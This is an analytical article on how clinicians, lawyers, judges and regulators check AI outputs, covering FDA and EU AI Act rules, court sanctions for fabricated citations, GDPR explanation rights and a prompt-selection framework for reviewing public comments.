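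A system that accepts free text can encounter far more situations than anyone could test. FDA therefore borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who don't have to face every possible case before they qualify. In this competency-based approach, developers would first run a large set of tests on the finished product, not just the model inside it. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, expressing uncertainty and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The communication tests would cover automation bias.

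Developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. They could test the product on past cases, or run it in a hospital while hiding its outputs from the staff who treat patients. They could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers on real cases, or run a prospective study. FDA doesn't think every product would need one. Where no single answer is right, FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel's consensus or with a median clinician. These standards are quite different, since a product that only matched the median would do worse than about half of all clinicians.

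FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a change in the inputs or results over time. Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument has some force, though the consultancy's clients would also save money. The burden would fall on patients harmed before monitoring detects the fault, and on whoever has to supply the reviewing clinicians.

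The FDA wants to know how device makers could detect updates to another company's underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model companies could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that these files would not authorise a model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

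FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. Covington reports that some agents may not be devices, and that the agency is asking whether those that are devices need extra oversight. One proposed test area, specific to agents, is whether an agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before an irreversible action. Stopping for a person amounts to an approval step, and the reviewer would need to see the agent's earlier steps as well as the proposed action.

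It is unclear how many existing products this would affect. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a conversational model as its interface but a fixed protocol to govern treatment. The two accounts may differ over whether such a product counts as generative.

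### Should developers or clinicians answer for errors?

FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One dispute is over who should be responsible when a product is wrong. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

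This argument is persuasive for errors that can be detected only across many cases. Suppose a model omits an allergy from one summary in 500. A doctor who reads five summaries a day would encounter the error about once every 100 working days. She might not notice it, and if she did, she would have no way to know whether it was a fluke. The developer can test thousands of cases, collect reports from many hospitals and change the product. Doctors also often have little say in which software their hospital buys, which may be one reason those in the AMA's survey ranked clear liability first.

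The argument for leaving responsibility with clinicians is that they and their hospitals see things the developer can't. The doctor examines the patient, can ask about allergies and decides whether to follow the advice. The hospital connects the software to its records, decides how much time staff have to review the output and may also write the prompts. A developer that had to answer for every bad outcome might withdraw a useful product or restrict it until it was no longer useful.

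Business groups have focused mainly on regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, with refinements, and calls for clinician oversight to be central to the rules. It warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to good tools and discourage investment.

An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices produced a similar split. Medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, while patients called for stronger reporting (MedTech Dive counted more than 100 comments). Device makers wanted FDA to use its existing controls, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* also reports. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because device makers can oppose new duties for themselves without saying that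 doctors should answer for a faulty product.

FDA could settle only part of the dispute. It can require manufacturers to test and monitor their devices, but it doesn't regulate how doctors practise, and courts mostly decide under state law who compensates an injured patient. Even if FDA gave the provider groups everything they want, a doctor could still face a malpractice claim for following bad advice from a device.

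Software can be exempt from device law partly because a clinician can check it. FDA does not review exempt products in advance, and the clinician is the main safeguard. Tougher duties on device makers would give them a stronger reason to design products that qualify for the exemption, which would return the checking to the doctors who had asked for relief.

It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to who can detect each kind of error than to give it all to one party. The developer would answer for error rates and undisclosed weaknesses, the hospital for how it installed the software, and the doctor for conflicts between the software's output and what she knew or could readily have found out about her patient. In the pneumonia case, people could still disagree about whether she should have asked about allergies.

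### US rules that require a person

FDA's fourth condition is about whether a clinician can review a recommendation. Some states go further and require that someone actually does.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

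The ban covers refusals and delays, so an insurer can apparently let software approve requests on its own. This distinction is sensible, because a wrong refusal can keep a patient from treatment while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But the law sets no minimum time for the professional's review, so an insurer could have a model draft each refusal and a physician sign dozens of them in an hour. An auditor would need to know what was on the physician's screen, and for how long, to find out whether the physician had considered each patient's history.

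Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, applies to practitioners themselves. They may use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. A Texas doctor who let the assistant's summary go into the pneumonia patient's file without reading it would therefore break a state rule even if the summary was correct. However, the duty to review does not cover what the AI left out.

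Illinois has a narrower law for psychotherapy. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

The federal health department runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic patient record software, and most hospitals use certified software. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified software to give users structured information about the predictive decision support they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including the tool's purpose, its training data and the results of tests for validity and fairness. It applies whether or not the FDA considers the software a device, so it could fill some of the gap the exemption leaves.

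That information may not remain available, because in December 2025 the department proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement. A hospital should check whether a final version has taken effect before it relies on the list, and can ask for the same items in its contract with the supplier. Small clinics have less bargaining power, so they would lose more if the requirement were removed.

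### The EU's AI Act

In US device law, a clinician's ability to review software's advice can help keep that software outside regulation. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight for every high-risk system, and adding it doesn't make a medical device any less high-risk.

AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. EU device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the antibiotic tool would probably be high-risk in Europe, even in a version exempt in the United States. The Act also separately lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. A scribe that only drafts notes probably falls outside both groups.

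These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical-device software normally belongs to the second group, whose original deadline was August 2027.

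In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the device regulations, to stop applying the Act's high-risk requirements directly to medical devices and to write AI requirements into device law instead. Makers of high-risk medical software already have to comply with device law. Unless the proposal becomes law, they will also have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028.

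Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act doesn't explicitly require them to contain every prompt, answer and retrieved passage. A hospital could therefore have logs that comply with the Act but don't show why the penicillin allergy was missing.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the developer (the "provider") to make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the human oversight measures, and how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. Most of this resembles FDA's disclosure list. Neither FDA nor the EU requires a trace of the model's calculation, though the EU's instructions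 must describe any features that help explain an output.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. A hospital might comply by having doctors approve every antibiotic suggestion, or by having a pharmacist monitor a less risky tool and step in when something looks wrong. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

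Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, usually the hospital and not the individual doctor. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support that they need. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It has to monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell the developer about serious incidents. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. (For the listed uses, it must also tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and some of them can ask for an explanation.)

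The support requirement may be the most useful to a doctor. A hospital that gives her 30 seconds to review each recommendation would struggle to argue that it had supported her oversight, even if she had the training and authority to reject them all. But the Act does not specify review times or caseloads, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much time is enough. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because a missed tumour can take longer than that to be discovered, and by then the hospital may have deleted the record of what its doctor saw.

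## What must a lawyer or judge check?

In legal practice, the main duty falls on the individual lawyer who signs a document, whereas medical device law mostly places duties on the companies that make software and the hospitals that use it. The lawyer's duty is much older than language models and has always covered drafts written by trainees.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules, but most states base theirs on the ABA's. Four of the duties it covers are relevant to review.

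- Competence. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, though not an expert's, and may not rely on its output uncritically.
- Confidentiality. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's secrets could surface in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering case information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.
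- Supervision. The managers of a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them.
- Candour towards the court. Before filing a document, the lawyer must review the model's analysis and citations, and correct false statements of law or fact, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments.

Under the opinion, how much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI is generative AI). A lawyer who uses a model to summarise hundreds of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. Using a model to generate ideas may need even less checking, but court filings don't qualify for reduced checking.

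The contract example is a form of testing before use and has the same weakness, because accurate summaries of twenty leases are poor evidence that a tool will accurately summarize a long loan agreement. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the ABA gives no number either, so each firm has to design its own procedure.

Later guidance has mostly applied the same duties to particular tools. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, for example, covers software that records, transcribes and summarises conversations with clients. It calls for lawyers to get the client's consent and to check the accuracy of transcripts and summaries they rely on.

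### Should lawyers have to disclose that they used AI?

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. Canada's Federal Court asks parties to declare when a document contains AI-generated content. A commentator quoted by TechNewsWorld says more than 300 US federal judges have orders or rules on AI in filings.

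Other courts have decided against such a rule. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in a pleading. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, drafted a rule much like Starr's and then dropped it. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, writes that the court received thirteen comments, and that many of the commenters argued that existing rules already oblige lawyers to file accurate documents. The court posted a reminder on its website instead.

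A certificate makes the signer stop and think, and it may reach people without a lawyer, who are less likely to know the general rules. Disclosure also gives the judge and the other side a reason to check the filing more closely. But research services now have generative AI built in, so a lawyer may not know whether she has "used AI", and if nearly everyone discloses AI use, the judge no longer learns anything from the disclosure. A lawyer who hasn't checked her citations may also sign a certificate without much thought.

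A court rule can avoid some of these problems by regulating the citations in a filing rather than the tool used to write it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This requirement applies equally to errors people make without AI, and the rule doesn't have to define AI. Courts can also require certificates only from lawyers they have sanctioned. According to Vaquill, the Ninth Circuit's June 2026 decision in *Lnu v. Blanche* required a sanctioned firm to certify its filings for two years.

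False citations increased in the Fifth Circuit after it chose not to adopt a rule requiring certificates, but they also increased in courts that had such a rule. Only a comparison of similar courts with and without the requirement could show whether certificates reduce false citations.

### How courts punish false citations

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which deals with two cases. In the first, a man wanted the council to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister's written argument cited five rulings that don't exist. It also said the council had to house him during the review, but the statute says only that it "may". The council's solicitor couldn't find the rulings and asked for copies. The man's legal team replied that these were "cosmetic errors".

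The barrister, who was still in training, denied having used AI tools for her research. The court thought that either she had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because her supervisors might also have been at fault, but they referred her to her regulator. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

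The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The client did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist. Many of the others didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the point they were cited for. One of the invented rulings was attributed to the judge who was deciding the application.

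The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court did not think that telling the tool not to answer when unsure, as an English tribunal had suggested, would materially reduce the risk of error.

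In both cases, several people had handled the document. The law centre did not normally check the citations of the barristers it hired, and the second solicitor's lawyer told the court that a barrister had seen the papers and not mentioned the fakes. An extra reviewer adds little if each reviewer assumes that another has looked up the cases. The court therefore told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask at future hearings whether they had. Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance, but this had evidently not been enough.

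*Fletcher* (February 2026) matters because it comes from a US federal appeals court and lists the errors in a lawyer's brief one by one. The lawyer was appealing a lower court's penalty against a colleague for failing to investigate a claim. The appeal succeeded, but her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. It cited one ruling as reversing a penalty that the ruling had upheld. The court concluded that she had used AI for much or all of the brief, had checked none of it and had then been evasive. It fined her $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

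*From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a New York trademark case in which a defence lawyer filed three documents with false citations, two of them after the court had begun asking about the first. In the main brief, 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The judgment was hard on the client, who had even less chance than the judge of spotting a fake case.

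### How common are false citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of rulings that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. On 12 October, when the total was 2,184, Vaquill counted 1,492 cases from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. A professional sanction was recorded in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where there was a payment, the median was $3,000.

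Many entries in the total record only a warning or a demand for an explanation rather than a punishment. Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, but in some of the cases nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He relies partly on tips from the public, and he covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get. A barrister keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) describes as covering confirmed and suspected cases.

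The true number of false citations must be higher than the database's count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) explains that courts miss some false citations and let others pass without comment. Most state trial courts also decide matters without a detailed written order. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

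The trend is also unclear. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 cases in US courts in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Robert's quarterly figures for the database fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as he adds older rulings. The count would also fall if the errors had become harder to notice.

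### The errors that courts miss

Legal Reader cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in such cases. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These figures include only errors that somebody caught, so they probably overstate the share of fabricated citations, which are the easiest to catch.

| Error | How the lawyer can find it | Who else might notice |
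| --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation | The opponent or judge, within minutes |
| The case is real but the quotation isn't | Search the text of the ruling | Anyone who opens the ruling |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Read the ruling | An opponent who reads it closely |
| A relevant case is missing | Search again by another route | An opponent whom that case helps |
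| The argument harms the client | Consider the client's whole position | Perhaps nobody |

The third error is citing a real case for the wrong point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a search in KeyCite, a service lawyers have trusted for decades to check whether a ruling is still good law, does not catch this error. A reader who skims the case may also miss the error, because the case often comes from a related area of law. Elrod observes that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases.

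A hurried correction can make an error harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around invented quotations in a brief but left in the false statements of law. A program that compares quotations with the original rulings would then have nothing to flag. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the court called it a coverup when lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them.

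The duty of candour mostly doesn't cover omissions either. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases "of which the lawyer is aware", and the ABA's rule on adverse rulings likewise covers only those the lawyer knows. The pump manufacturer's lawyer used a research tool that missed the recent appeal ruling against caps on damages. She wouldn't break either rule by leaving the ruling out of her brief, because she didn't know about it. Her search may have been incompetent, but the court has no reason to investigate it, and her client might have to sue her to find out how she did it.

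*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. The adversarial system doesn't catch these mistakes because the opposing lawyer benefits from them. Suppose a model drafts a defence for the pump manufacturer that concedes the pump was faulty and argues only about the amount of damage. If the company had a good case that the customer installed the pump wrongly, the customer's lawyer will not point this out. Checking the brief's citations may not reveal the mistake either, since they could all be accurate.

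### When the false citations are the judge's

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Both judges wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that October to explain what had happened.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix in an opinion that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. He wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, and that his chambers had released the draft by mistake before the usual review. His ban on such tools had been verbal, and he has since put a policy in writing and strengthened the review.

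Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who were not part of the case and quoted words that were not in the law. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from the case record, and the court published an early draft that had not gone through the normal checks. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, with printed copies of all cited cases attached.

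By the judges' accounts, then, the errors got through because the review didn't happen. Attaching the printed cases addresses this, because a clerk can't print a ruling that doesn't exist, and a missing printout is easy to see. It helps less when the draft misreads a real case, which the second clerk has to catch by reading. A court could also have its filing system reject any opinion without a recorded citation check.

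More recent entries in Charlotin's database suggest that the problem goes beyond two chambers. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that don't exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order, and the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as the source of the errors in that case. US judges often sign orders that the winning side drafted, so a lawyer's false citation can end up in a ruling even if the judge didn't use AI.

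The National Center for State Courts, which advises US state courts, classifies uses of AI as minimal, moderate, high or unacceptable risk, and expects closer human involvement as the risk rises. For a minimal-risk task, such as formatting a public notice, staff might only need to look over the result. For a moderate-risk task, such as a research summary, someone should check the sources before anyone relies on it. For a high-risk task, such as helping to draft a ruling, a judge must go back to the evidence and form her own view. For an unacceptable use, such as automated decisions on imprisonment, review is not enough, and a person has to make the decision from the start.

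A task can change level as the work goes on. A clerk may ask for a summary of the case record just to familiarize herself with the case, then paste half the summary into a draft order.

### Courts under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court are also high-risk, so the AI Arbitrator would probably be high-risk in the EU. Administrative work that doesn't affect the ruling, such as removing names from published judgments, isn't in this category.

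A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a later assessment. Software that sorts incoming filings by type would likely qualify. A tool that summarises witness evidence is more doubtful. Its summary is preparation, but the judge may never read the full testimony. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

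Whether a system falls in the high-risk category depends on what its developer intends it for. Law firms' own research tools fall outside the category, although they may return the same wrong case to a lawyer that a court's tool returns to a judge. A general chatbot isn't intended for courts either, so the Act's safeguards might not apply at all when an intern consults one privately, as in New Jersey. If a court formally adopted the same chatbot for legal research, the Act could treat the court as the provider of a high-risk system, with the developer's duties. This gives courts some reason to buy a purpose-built product, and perhaps also to let informal use continue.

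When the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, each court will have to assign people to oversee such systems. Banks (2026) argues that oversight is too large a task for judges alone, and she seems right about much of it. A judge, like the doctor who meets a rare omission once in 100 working days, sees too few of a tool's errors to recognise a pattern. Nor can a judge test the tool on old cases between hearings or see what it did in a colleague's courtroom.

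Still, only the judge can decide whether the evidence proves a claim, and having an official review her reasoning while the case is open would threaten her independence. It makes sense to share the other checks. The court's technical staff and lawyers could test a tool before use, examine samples from closed cases and tell judges which mistakes to expect. The parties could see and correct an AI summary before the judge relies on it, as they do with the AI Arbitrator. The judge would then check the sources for the points her ruling depends on.

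The main objection is that whoever chooses and adjusts the tool gains influence over many rulings at once. A justice ministry that is often a defendant in the courts using the tool would be a poor choice for this role. A body run by judges would be safer, especially if it published its test results, though small court systems may struggle to pay for one.

### What can the affected person demand?

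In the EU, someone disadvantaged by a computer's output can rely on two laws. Article 22 of the older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

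An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a person whom a lender then refused. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person couldn't get a useful explanation from either company, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't have to disclose it.

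The ruling is about a score from another company, so it is unclear how far it extends to a draft that a language model writes inside the deciding organisation. But its reasoning seems to apply to an insurer whose physician signs dozens of model-written refusals in an hour.

Article 15 gives people access to their data and, at least for automated decisions under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, including which of her data went into the result and how. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed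 the outcome could. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the secret against her right of access.

The "actually used" standard is hard to meet with a language model. A bank can work out from a simple scoring formula that €200 more in monthly income would have changed the result. An organisation can't work this out from a language model's written reasons, but it could change one fact in the file and run the step again, several times because the output can vary by chance. If the result flips whenever the date of an arrest changes, the date mattered. This test is more trustworthy than asking the model, but it covers only the facts that someone thought to change.

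The second law is the AI Act. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the system's output. It applies to nearly all of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as courts, asylum and emergency triage, but not to products that are high-risk because they are medical devices, so the pneumonia patient could not use it to ask about the antibiotic tool. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

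None of these rights gives the reviewer what she needs. For example, an asylum claim might fail because a model's summary of the applicant's interview gives a different arrest date from his written statement. An explanation for the applicant should tell him that the official relied on a software summary and that the conflicting dates counted against him. He'll know at once what went wrong and can appeal.

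Before she decided, the official needed to see the passage of the transcript beside the summary, along with a warning that the tool sometimes gets dates wrong. An auditor would want the prompt, the model's version and the error rate over several hundred interviews. That error rate would be of little use to the applicant, because it can't establish what he said in his own interview. The auditor couldn't tell from the applicant's letter whether the wrong date was the only such error or one of fifty.

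## How can experts inspect and correct each step of a workflow?

An auditor needs a record of what the software did at each step to find out whether the wrong arrest date in the asylum summary was a one-off. If the tool keeps getting dates wrong, someone also has to fix the step that causes the errors, and an official with a full caseload has little time to experiment with prompts. Raab and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research laboratory, built a framework for both tasks. It records every step and uses occasional expert ratings to choose better prompts while people are using the system. They name healthcare and law as possible uses but tested it on public comments about environmental reviews.

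US agencies have to consider such comments when they review projects like solar farms, and some projects attract thousands of letters. PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a conference talk by Reilly Raab, estimates that the work takes about five minutes per comment. Experts mark the passages that raise a substantive point and sort them into categories, such as "cultural resources", so that the agency can respond. This resembles the document review in the pump lawsuit, except that there may be 60 categories instead of two.

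### A record of every step

The group's application, also called CommentNEPA, has four steps. Ordinary code runs them in the same order every time.

1. Summarise each letter.
2. List the concerns in the letter, with quotations that support each one.
3. Assign each concern to one or more categories.
4. Summarise each category, citing the letters.

To create a step, a developer declares its input type, its output type and what it should do. A separate model call then turns this declaration into a prompt. In the pump lawsuit, the lawyer would only have to describe the task, without knowing how to write a prompt.

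The software then restricts the model to outputs of the declared type. In step 3, for example, the model must choose from a fixed list of categories. After step 2, ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the letter, allowing for small differences in spelling. This check takes no expert time, and a similar one against the published rulings should have caught the 16 fabricated quotations in *Fletcher*. The check doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the point.

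The software's database links each output to its prompt, its rating and the earlier outputs it came from. Suppose a final summary says the public favours "Alternative 5", a version of a solar plan that would confine development to disturbed land near power lines. An expert who doubts this can follow the links back to the individual concerns, then to the quotations and the letters. If a letter actually opposes Alternative 5, step 2 misread it. If the letter supports it but the concern is in the wrong category, the fault is in step 3. Either way, she can open the prompt that the step used. This traceability goes beyond what the EU's logging rules explicitly require.

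An omission is harder to trace because there is no output to click on. If step 2 overlooks a concern, the expert has to start from the letter and work forwards. The links also show which texts went into a step, but not which words in them led the model to its answer.

In his talk, Raab said that an expert could inspect, criticise or revise any output. Criticism affects which prompts the software uses later. He also planned for the software to infer feedback from revisions, so that an expert who corrected a summary would not have to rate it as well.

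### Choosing between prompts

Each rated output has a loss, a number that is low for good outputs and high for bad ones. The software averages the losses for each prompt. When it has tried n prompts, it chooses prompt i for the next case with probability

P(i) = exp(−βL_i) ÷ [exp(−βL_0) + exp(−βL_1) + … + exp(−βL_n)]

where L_i is the average loss of prompt i. L_0 belongs to an extra option, "explore", which writes a new prompt and uses it. Nobody knows how good an unwritten prompt will be, so the software assumes that it will be average and sets L_0 to the mean of the other losses. The number β controls how strongly the software favours prompts that have done well.

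If three prompts have average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss for exploring is their mean, 0.5. With β = 3, the four exponentials are 0.549, 0.223, 0.091 and 0.223, which add up to 1.086. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the middle column below.

| Option | Average loss | β = 0 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
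| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |
| Explore | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Mathematicians call this a many-armed bandit problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who must decide whether to keep playing the best one so far or try another. Raab and colleagues want to keep the total loss low during use, because an expert has to correct every bad output.

But exploring raises the expected loss on the next case. With β = 3, the loss is about 0.37, compared with 0.2 for prompt A alone. That may be acceptable for sorting letters, but in a hospital, a prompt that nobody had tried before would be used for about one patient in five. It seems safer to explore on past cases and use only well-tested prompts on current patients, even though the system would then learn more slowly.

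The rule also makes the system harder to audit. Several prompts are in use at once and how often each is used keeps changing, so an error rate from March may not apply in June. An auditor can use the database to group outputs by prompt, and CommentNEPA's interface processes letters in batches of, for example, 100, with expert feedback between batches. A hospital could keep its prompts fixed for much longer than one batch.

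Raab's group demonstrated the rule on a toy task. A model had to count how many words in a sentence contained "rare letters", without being told which letters were rare. The hidden definition stood in for an expert's unstated preferences, and a wrong count had a loss of 1. Over 100 trials, as the researchers raised β from 0 to 1, the average loss fell. The selection was mild even at β = 1, where a perfect prompt is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that is always wrong.

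The toy task also shows why experts should read the winning prompt. The paper lists the hidden letters as Q, W, X and Z in one place and J, Q, X and Z in another. Both definitions give a count of four for its sample sentence, "Pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs". A prompt with the wrong definition would therefore produce the right count for that sentence, and only someone who read the prompt would notice the error.

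### The critique step

Experts can't rate enough outputs to compare dozens of prompts. The framework therefore adds a critique step, a second model call that reads the first call's input and output, rates the output and explains the rating. These ratings count towards the loss of each prompt for the first step.

The critique step has its own competing prompts, and the software chooses among them with the same rule. A critique prompt's loss is the squared difference between its rating of an output and an expert's. If the prompt rates a summary's loss at 0.4 and the expert rates it at 0.7, the prompt's own loss is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. A rating of 0.6 would have reduced that to 0.01. Over time, the software should favour critique prompts whose ratings are close to the experts'.

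Suppose an expert rates five summaries from a batch of 100 letters. If each summary came from a different prompt, one rating per prompt would be little evidence of which prompt was best. With the critique step, all five ratings help choose a critique prompt, and the critique then rates all 100 summaries. The software has the model revise each summary until the ratings stop improving or are high enough, then passes on the version with the best rating, so the critique can rate several versions of each summary. With three versions per letter, five expert ratings lead to 300 model ratings. Those 300 ratings contain no more information about the expert's judgment than her original five, so if the critique misrepresents her judgment, it will repeat the error throughout the batch.

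### What the tests on 1,616 letters found

Raab and colleagues ran CommentNEPA on letters from four past reviews and compared its output with the labels experts had made at the time for the official documents.

| Review | Letters | Quote precision | Quote recall | Number of categories | Category precision | Category recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fuel factory licence | 49 | 90.7% | 47.0% | 19 | 53.8% | 57.1% |
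| Nuclear power plant licence | 82 | 58.0% | 30.1% | 39 | 37.0% | 42.0% |
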